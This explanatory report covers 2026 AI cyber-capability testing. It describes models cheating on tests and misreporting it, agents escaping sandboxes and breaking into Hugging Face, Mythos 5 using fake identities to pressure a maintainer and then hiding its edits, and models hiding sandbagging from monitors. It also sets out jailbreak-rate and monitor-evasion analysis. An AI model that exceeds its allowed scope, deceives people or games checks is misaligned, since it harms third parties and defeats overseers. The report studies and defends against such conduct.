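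The promises applied to American officials. In September, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). A few weeks earlier, AISI had disclosed that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during its cyber tests. Neither side has publicly explained the decision.

### What a 99 per cent block rate shows

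An attacker can get past a safeguard that blocks 99 per cent of attempts by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent after 10 attempts, 50 per cent after 69 and 63 per cent after 100.

Real attempts are not independent. A classifier may block the same request every time, so that repeating it gains nothing. An attacker would therefore change the request, but the 99 per cent figure covers only the technique Amazon reported. If a modified version got through 10 per cent of the time, seven independent attempts would give a better than even chance of success. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also notes that the model can still find the flaws, because the classifier detects the request without removing the ability. Anthropic says the classifier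 targets the behaviour Amazon described, so it may also stop some variations, but the company did not report how well it does this.

Getting past the classifier once may not help an attacker much. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to be useful, and a long attack may require many separate answers. If it needs 20 and each takes an average of 100 attempts, the attacker must make about 2,000 attempts, nearly all of which the classifier would flag. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days so that it can spot such patterns and shut down the attack, but the block rate alone doesn't show whether it would do so in time.

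The time experts need to break the safeguards is more informative, because experts adapt as a real attacker would. AISI reported in 2025 that its testers needed hours instead of minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a 40-fold increase in expert effort. That is a large improvement, but a few hours of work would not deter a criminal group or a hostile state that wanted Mythos 5's abilities. Testing Fable 5's new classifier in the same way would take a skilled team several days, using attack methods the team chose itself. CAISI may have done this, but neither it nor Anthropic has described such a test.

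### No agreed standard for safeguards

Before the launch, the testers had reported that Fable 5's safeguards were strong but breakable. Amazon reported another bypass, and the government and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from it. They had never agreed on how strong the safeguards needed to be. On 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

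Anthropic had argued on 12 June that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a general rule, "essentially halt all new model deployments". During the talks, officials reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody can bypass. Anthropic's argument is strong against that demand, because AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. But an official told Axios that the government was concerned only with models at or above the level of Mythos. Even a ban limited to those models would soon affect every leading developer.

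The arguments on both sides suggest at least four possible standards, and Fable 5's result depends on which one a government chooses.

| Possible standard | Fable 5 on 12 June | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can bypass the safeguards | Failed | Probably no current model would pass |
| Nobody has found a universal jailbreak | Passed provisionally | The result may change with more testing, and AISI had not finished |
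| A bypass gives no more help than other public models | Passed according to Anthropic, failed according to officials | The standard loosens whenever another developer releases a stronger model |
| The safeguards withstand several days of expert attack | Unclear | Testers must agree on how much of an attack counts as a success |

The last standard is close to what Anthropic said it expected of its own classifiers. It is also the most practical of the four, since a government could set in advance the number of days, the skill of the testers and the tasks. Under such a rule, the model would have either passed or failed on 9 June given AISI's partial jailbreak, before hundreds of millions of people had access to it.

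The executive order did not fill this gap, because it set no minimum strength for the safeguards on a covered frontier model.

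## July to December 2026: models that cheat or leave the test

The dispute over Fable 5 was about what customers might do with a released model. Disclosures in the following weeks showed that models could also do harm during testing. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models had attacked real companies or people during cyber tests without being told to. The White House finalised its own voluntary tests days after the first two disclosures.

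In most of these cases, the model was trying to complete its task in a way the testers had not intended. Success through such a shortcut does not show that the model has the skill being tested. The shortcut is also dangerous when the model is good at hacking and runs without its usual safeguards, as models normally do in capability tests.

### How often models cheat

AISI counts a model as cheating if it takes a shortcut to the goal that breaks a stated rule or goes beyond what the task allows, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. The word does not imply intent to deceive. AISI ran five models 475 times each on capture-the-flag tasks, and all five cheated without being prompted to. The rates below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and the ranges are 95 per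 cent Wilson intervals calculated from them.

| Model | Runs with detected cheating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.3–17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.9–15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.8–14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.8–12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.7–10.6% |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the three GPT models could easily be. The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because a model that cheats once on a task may well cheat on it again.

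AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability. Mythos Preview, the stronger of the two Claude models, cheated least. AISI thinks cheating depends more on the details of training, including the training meant to make models follow their developers' intentions. Five models from two companies are too few to rule out a link. Even if more capable models cheat no more often, they could find shortcuts that do more damage or are harder to notice.

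The models searched the internet for solutions, probed the evaluation software for answers, attacked machines outside the exercise, and sometimes guessed. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

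The rates are lower bounds because the AI monitor that AISI used to search the records may have missed some cases. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. If such a monitor caught 80 per cent of the cheating and raised no false alarms, a detected rate of 14.1 per cent would mean a true rate of 17.6 per cent.

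When asked, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and even when they acknowledged the action, they often presented it as permitted. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. Opus 4.7, which sets the length of its own reasoning, wrote none in 87 per cent of its cheating cases. In 40 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action. The Decoder describes a run in which Sol questioned whether one action would break the rules and then took a different prohibited action. Testers therefore have to check what the model did, and AISI has people as well as the monitor review the records.

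### What cheating does to a score

Suppose a model returns the correct flag in 285 of 475 runs, a score of 60 per cent, and the testers then discover that it cheated in 67 of those 285 runs, leaving 218 honest solutions. The score drops to 46 per cent (218 of 475) if the testers count the 67 runs as failures, or to 53 per cent (218 of 408) if they exclude them.

Neither correction is exactly right, because nobody knows how many of the 67 the model could have solved honestly. Its true score is between 46 per cent, if it could have solved none of them, and 60 per cent, if it could have solved them all. Throwing the runs out assumes that they were about as difficult as the rest, but models probably cheat more on tasks they can't otherwise solve, so the true score is probably closer to 46. The cleanest solution is to close the shortcut and run the task again.

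AISI's percentages count attempts to cheat, some of which presumably failed. So GPT-5.4's detected cheating added at most 14 percentage points to its score, and probably less.

Cheating distorts results more when testers give a model several attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, as the British and US institutes did in 2024. If GPT-5.4 cheated independently in 14.1 per cent of attempts and had ten attempts at each task, it would cheat at least once on 78 per cent of tasks (1 − 0.859<sup>10</sup>). The figure for Mythos Preview would be 56 per cent. The real shares are lower if the cheating is concentrated on a few hard tasks, but a single false success changes the result on those tasks.

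Time horizons are vulnerable for the same reason, since a handful of false successes on the few longest tasks can change the estimate substantially. The Decoder reports that cheating also heavily compromised METR's investigation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cheating on a test can still be evidence of hacking ability. If a model can break into the scoring software, a criminal could use the same ability outside the test. Testers need the corrected score to learn whether the model can exploit a particular kind of flaw, but they would lose useful information if they discarded the cheating runs without describing them.

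### How the models reached the internet

All the models in the incidents below ended up on the open internet, but they got there in different ways.

| Test | Internet access the testers intended | How the models got online |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests, which led to the break-in at Hugging Face | None | The models got around the controls |
| Anthropic's tests with an outside partner, four cases | None | A configuration error left the connection open |
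| OpenAI's test with Irregular | None | A configuration error left the connection open |
| AISI's test in July | Open access | AISI had allowed it |

Only OpenAI's internal tests involved an escape from a closed environment. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) calls it the first publicly known case. An escape shows that a model can defeat barriers. Where the connection was already open, the incident shows only what the model did with it, and better barriers would not have helped unless someone had put them in place.

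### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a real software flaw into a working attack. The models had no direct internet access, but they could use an internal, internet-connected service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used this service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

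This had begun in May, while OpenAI was training a research model it did not intend to release. An internal team noticed some of the activity late that month, but the managers who handled a service outage in early July did not know it was significant. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents were back online and had a new message board.

The agents then looked for the answers to their tasks on other companies' systems. One agent found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had accidentally exposed. The agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtain a limited amount of private data. The research model did most of this, but copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.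 Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents.

The agents concentrated on tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) were unsolved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. OpenAI also found that attempts to cheat had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Training rewards a model for passing a task, so if a shortcut passes, training can teach the model to look for more shortcuts.

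Most of the agents already had the correct flag, having worked out how to obtain it from public code. They kept hacking because the published version of the test also checks whether the model used the intended flaw. OpenAI's internal version did not check this, so the days of hacking did not improve their scores.

The message board also undermined the test statistics, which treat each run as a separate attempt. When agents share credentials and discoveries, a success may depend on work from many runs, and the successful run's token budget no longer measures all the tokens needed to achieve it. The result still matters for security because a real attacker could also run many cooperating copies, but it doesn't measure what one agent can do alone.

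Another developer reported a smaller breach of a sandbox, the isolated environment in which testers run a model. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, bypassed the restrictions of a sandbox based on AISI's testing framework and copied answers from the code-sharing site GitHub, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

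### Connections left open by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of earlier test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, in a set of runs its first search had missed, and disclosed it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then widened the search to about 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

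The same outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. The instructions also did not define which systems the model was allowed to attack.

In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried and failed to end its task, then attacked outside systems.

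Anthropic at first treated these incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that everything they could reach was simulated. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

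OpenAI had a similar problem in a test with Irregular. The testers had told GPT-5.6 Sol that it had no internet access, but a configuration error let it go online, and it used a basic flaw to break into a real website. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that OpenAI thinks the model believed the site was part of the exercise. Such statements about what a model believed deserve some caution after Anthropic's change of mind. According to InfoCom, Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had also broken into an outside company because of a similar testing error.

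### AISI's own incident

AISI had deliberately given its models internet access so that they would have the resources of a human attacker, who can look things up and download tools. In late July it compared two cyber ranges using 122 runs across seven models. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the limits of the exercise, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several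 cases only people's vigilance had prevented harm.

Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Sol did so in one of 35, or 3 per cent. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The rate for a run without such help may be lower.

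Even so, 21 per cent is far higher than the rate Anthropic found in its own records. The three incidents it reported in July came from six runs among about 141,000, or roughly one in 23,500. The two rates are not directly comparable, because many of Anthropic's runs may have had no internet connection. AISI's test also combined conditions that encourage misbehaviour. The task was hard, the agents had open internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to leave outside systems alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, because it also occurred in some agents that had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

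AISI then began looking for similar behaviour in its older tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 past records.

### Why Mythos 5 kept attacking

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 23 October 2026) examined the role of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the detailed results in a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

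During a long task, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue, while a simulator produced the results of its actions, or asked it about the maintainer. As they added information, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. With all 16 pieces added, it still continued the attack in every sample.

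An explicit prohibition had a much larger effect. When the summary also had a section telling the model not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. The Wilson interval for that rate is about 4 to 30 per cent, so clear instructions probably prevent most such attacks but are not safe to rely on alone.

Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it argued that a file of instructions for AI coding assistants meant the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the task continue. If the model were simply bad at weighing evidence, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion. Less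 capable Claude models also made fewer of these errors.

The experiment's main weakness is that the maintainer in the replays was simulated, so a model that said so was correct, whatever its reasons. The researchers also had to rely heavily on the models' own answers and written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the behaviour. But Anthropic found the same bias in its separate PyPI case.

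To test whether other models would do this, AISI created 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The rate was 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring than it seems, because when it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning rather than harm or the limits of the task.

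### Test awareness and scores that are too low

The newer Claude models may have low rates because they respect limits better, or because they are better at recognising a test of whether they do. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2 per cent of runs, but the newer Claude models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

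The problem had worsened by December. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The figure does not show that the model concluded it was being tested, or that it changed its behaviour as a result. But it leaves testers with little evidence of how the model acts when it has no such suspicion. If the model behaved perfectly in the four remaining cases out of 100, the Wilson interval for its rate of misconduct would still run from zero to 49 per cent. Even in those four, the model might have had a suspicion that it did not write down.

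Recognising a test affects hacking scores differently. A capture-the-flag task is openly an exercise, so a model that recognises it as a test has learned nothing the testers wanted to hide. Suspicion lowers the score only if it makes the model try less hard, for instance by refusing to attack something that looks like a trap. Once testers have ruled out cheating, a completed attack is good evidence of capability whatever the model suspected, because a model cannot demonstrate an ability it lacks.

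Failures are harder to interpret. Suppose a model could solve 60 per cent of tasks but abandons a fifth of its attempts for reasons unrelated to skill. Its measured score would be 48 per cent. If it abandons attempts at random, several tries at each task will recover most of the loss. But if it always holds back on a certain kind of task, more attempts or a larger token budget will not reveal its ability, because both help only when the model is trying.

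The 96 per cent figure comes from a test of conduct and is not evidence that Mythos 5.2's cyber scores were too low. In the July incidents, the models had the opposite problem, persisting with tasks they should have given up. But the figure means that testers have to check for underperformance before they treat a poor result as reassuring. They can compare differently worded versions of a task, compare a model with and without its training to refuse, and read failed runs for signs that the model stopped early. If one condition produces a clearly higher score, that score better indicates what an attacker could obtain.

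A model's doubts about whether its test environment is real could have a similar effect. In 89 per cent of AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools were returning made-up results, and it was right, because another AI model was generating them. Such suspicion may be much rarer in a cyber range, which runs actual software, but a model that thought its target was fake might behave differently or try less hard.

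A score can also be too low because of how testers define success. Anthropic's research model had already broken into real accounts when it stopped. If testers recorded only whether it returned the flag, that run would count as a failure, even though it showed more about the danger than many successful exercises do.

A government may delay or restrict a model unnecessarily if the model's score is too high, or let a dangerous model go on sale with weak safeguards if the score is too low.

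### Isolation and monitoring

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had made three changes by 1 October, with help from the NCSC, and could resume most testing. AISI had tightened control over internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reviewed the design of the tests and their environments. Testers must now justify internet access each time. AISI also promised more checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. These checks matter for safety as well as accuracy, because both AISI's and OpenAI's incidents involved impossible tasks.

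Anthropic stopped outside tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them by 31 August. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes a new classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the test environment. The classifier blocks these actions before they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI quarantined the research model's parameters, delayed some training, and said it was isolating its sandboxes more strictly and using much more computing power to monitor models' reasoning.

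The Mythos 5 case exposed a weakness in monitoring a model's reasoning. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the earlier incidents, those that reviewed the reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because they too accepted Mythos 5's repeated claims that everything was simulated. The new monitors that block actions during a test caught the behaviour reliably. This may be why Anthropic could say, as The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports, that its own systems would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's test immediately.

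Other governments drew similar conclusions. The US practices of 16 October, which The Vanguard USA summarises, recommend limiting a model to a short list of approved network connections, placing decoys that reveal when it goes outside its permitted limits, and checking that the shutdown system works before restarting. Australian government guidance of 12 November, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns testers not to rely on instructions or the model's built-in safeguards. An open letter with 499 signatures, including those of AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked organisations to keep models with hacking abilities disconnected from the internet by default.

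A model tested without internet access may score lower than it would when used by a human attacker, who can search for documentation and download tools. Scores from before and after the summer of 2026 are therefore not strictly comparable. Testers can restore some realism by supplying tools in advance or allowing a few monitored connections. AISI allowed no internet access for Zero Energy, the hardened network described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

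## August to December 2026: the first models rated critical for cyber risk

OpenAI was still tightening its sandboxes after the Hugging Face break-in when it found that its next model, Astra, was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had played no part in the break-in. After a few days of tests, the company concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, a rating it had never given a model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day.

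Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported on 10 August that Astra had reached critical hacking abilities. At that point OpenAI had only failed to rule them out, and it did not say Astra had reached them until 1 September. In the meantime, it gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that refuses fewer security requests.

### What "Critical" means

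The "Critical" rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a safety policy the company first published in December 2023. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

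The first condition is about breaking products such as browsers and operating systems, and the second is about running a whole attack. A hardened system is one its owner has strengthened, for instance by installing fixes and restricting accounts. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how strong a hardened one must be, so the rating depends partly on judgement. The rating is separate from the US government's category of covered frontier models, which has a secret threshold.

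OpenAI first treated a model as High, the level below Critical, in February 2026. Its policy requires stronger safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release, because a model this capable could cause harm inside the company without any malicious user. OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. In August it also stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules, and it did not restart its large training run for future versions until 28 August.

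### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) sets out the case for the Critical rating. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview had achieved the most serious kind of exploit for fewer than half of those flaws.

In case Astra had seen answers to the public test in training, OpenAI built a second test from another 20 serious flaws in the same part of Chrome, all made public between June and August 2026. Astra took control of the program far more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. During this test, Astra also found two zero-days, which it could hardly have memorised, and used them in an attack. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

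Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox, the barrier that normally confines malicious web code, and ran commands on the underlying computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

These results support the first condition better than the second, because they concern individual products and not an attack on an organisation. Even for the first, one browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems. The first condition also requires a model to work without human intervention, but OpenAI describes the assessments as expert-led and does not specify how much guidance the experts gave. OpenAI may have had unpublished results for other targets, and may also have preferred to err on the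 side of caution.

### Irregular's tests on real systems

The testing company Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Its main test, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model has to find a new flaw or work out how to use a known one, because none has been planted. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 challenges (38 per cent), a large improvement on Sol's 34 (15 per cent), but left most unsolved.

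| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Single skills: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Single skills: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single skills: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

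Irregular's advance predictions of how difficult the FrontierCyber challenges would be did not match the models' results well. Sol did about equally well at the three lower levels, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. No model succeeded at the Elite level, which is more informative, though a larger token budget might have changed that result. The last row shows that Astra was no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, which is important for judging later results.

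Astra found several zero-days during these tests. One, in a widely used open-source database, could let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off its sandbox, so the attack would not have worked by itself on an ordinary computer. Astra also found a way for an app on an up-to-date phone to change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them.

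Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating, but OpenAI's experts reported an escape from the sandbox, the step that Irregular's browser attack lacked. The experts may have chosen easier targets or been better at drawing out the model's abilities, and neither company names its hardest targets. Together, the two assessments suggest that Astra could break some well-protected products but not the best-protected ones Irregular tried, and whether that makes a model Critical depends on how much protection a target needs to count as "hardened".

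### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Some organisations received it that day, and Willison quotes OpenAI's plan to give access within days to paying ChatGPT customers and developers who build on its models. The rating therefore did not keep the model from the public for long, and OpenAI mainly restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

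At launch, OpenAI let customers use Astra for defensive tasks such as checking code for weaknesses but blocked it from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers received access for advanced security work, and vetted defenders were to get it later through Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's programme for security professionals. Anthropic had divided access similarly in June, when it sold Fable 5 to everyone and kept Mythos 5 for its partners.

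This arrangement depends on the safeguards. On OpenAI's collection of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. These rates come from a fixed set of attacks, so they don't show how long a skilled team would need to develop a new jailbreak. OpenAI also uses classifiers to catch requests that the model does not refuse, and makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky.

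OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its task. It gave Astra and Sol the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, along with a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. In AISI's simulated exercises, however, Astra tried far more often than Sol to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent tests of Astra also found violations of its permitted scope and gaps in monitoring.

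OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests without being caught, the company's monitors did not notice. This does not show that Astra holds back on its own initiative, but if a future model did so in a cyber screening, testers could not rely on its written reasoning to reveal it. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

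### What governments tested before the launches

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 2 August that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just demonstrated Astra to policymakers in Washington. Any launch was expected to go through the federal review that had staggered the release of GPT-5.6. Five days later OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" and selected safety organisations to test the model.

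The US government probably examined Astra before the launch, but the public record does not show what it tested or found. OpenAI's explanation of the rating on 1 September cites public and private benchmarks and expert assessments, but no government test. Until 17 September, American officials were sending developers lists of partners approved to use "a covered model" before its release. They may therefore have reviewed Astra, but the public summary of those messages does not identify the models.

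The evidence is better for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November and also rates Critical. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI published its findings on 1 December, about two weeks after the model's release.

### A network with no planted route

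AISI's test used a new cyber range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The test was meant to show whether a model could find its own way through a well-designed network, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The designers therefore deliberately placed no weaknesses in Zero Energy, whereas AISI's earlier ranges contained a series of them for the model to find.

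AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. It worked with SpecterOps, an American security company that had helped build AISI's earlier ranges. The NCSC helped review the security design. The review found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI.

The network has separate parts for corporate work, management and research. Each has its own administrators and is a "forest" in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Someone who gains control of one forest does not automatically control another. Help Net Security lists other protections, including a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software, which looks for and blocks malicious activity on individual machines.

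Each model started on a separate computer with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login credentials for it. Its goal was to recover a stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which can serve as a credential and would give it control of the Windows systems on the network. AISI gave the models no hints beyond this goal, switched off their cyber safeguards, kept the range offline, and monitored the models separately to keep them within the exercise.

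AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts that range with The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| First complete solution reported | April 2026 | December 2026 |
| Network | About 20 machines in four sections | Three separate Active Directory forests |
| Route to the goal | 32 steps through planted weaknesses | None planted |
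| Defences | Weak, with no defensive software | Hardened, with automated endpoint protection |
| People responding to the attack | None | None |
| Starting position | Inside, without passwords | Outside by design, but partly inside because of an error |
| Successful runs | 3 of 10 by Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 by a newer version | 12 of 12 by GPT-6.2 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs by GPT-6 Astra |

### Every completed run succeeded

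GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

Even a perfect record leaves some uncertainty about the true success rate. When all *n* runs succeed, the lower end of the Wilson interval simplifies to

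*n* / (*n* + *z*²)

where *z* is again 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 12 of 12 this gives 12 / 15.84, or about 76 per cent, and for 11 of 11 it gives 74 per cent. If the interrupted run counts as a failure, the lower end for GPT-6 Astra drops to 65 per cent. A model that succeeded only half the time would complete 12 runs in a row about once in 4,000 series, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

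The interval describes what would happen if AISI ran the same model on the same network again. It does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into at least 76 per cent of hardened networks. AISI tested the model on only one network, and repeating the test there does not show how it would perform on others.

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |
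| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

OpenAI released the newer model only ten or eleven weeks after its predecessor, but it was almost three times as fast and cost about 60 per cent less. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half the runs would have fitted within the 100 million-token limit that AISI set for The Last Ones. An unusually large token budget therefore does not explain the result.

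The models also worked in ways AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This required knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. Success in the earlier ranges had depended mostly on finding known kinds of weakness and using them in the right order.

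The result also fits the second condition in OpenAI's definition better than ExploitBench does, because the models devised an attack on a hardened network from a general goal. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the behaviour supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The fit is imperfect because the definition requires an end-to-end attack and the models skipped part of the beginning.

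### What made the test easier than a real attack

AISI had intended the models to take over the company's outward-facing machines first, but a mistake in the range's router let them skip that step. They could reach protected internal servers from their starting computer, though they still had no login credentials. AISI's own review had missed the mistake. AISI describes the resulting position as "assumed compromise", meaning that the test began as if an intruder had already gained a foothold.

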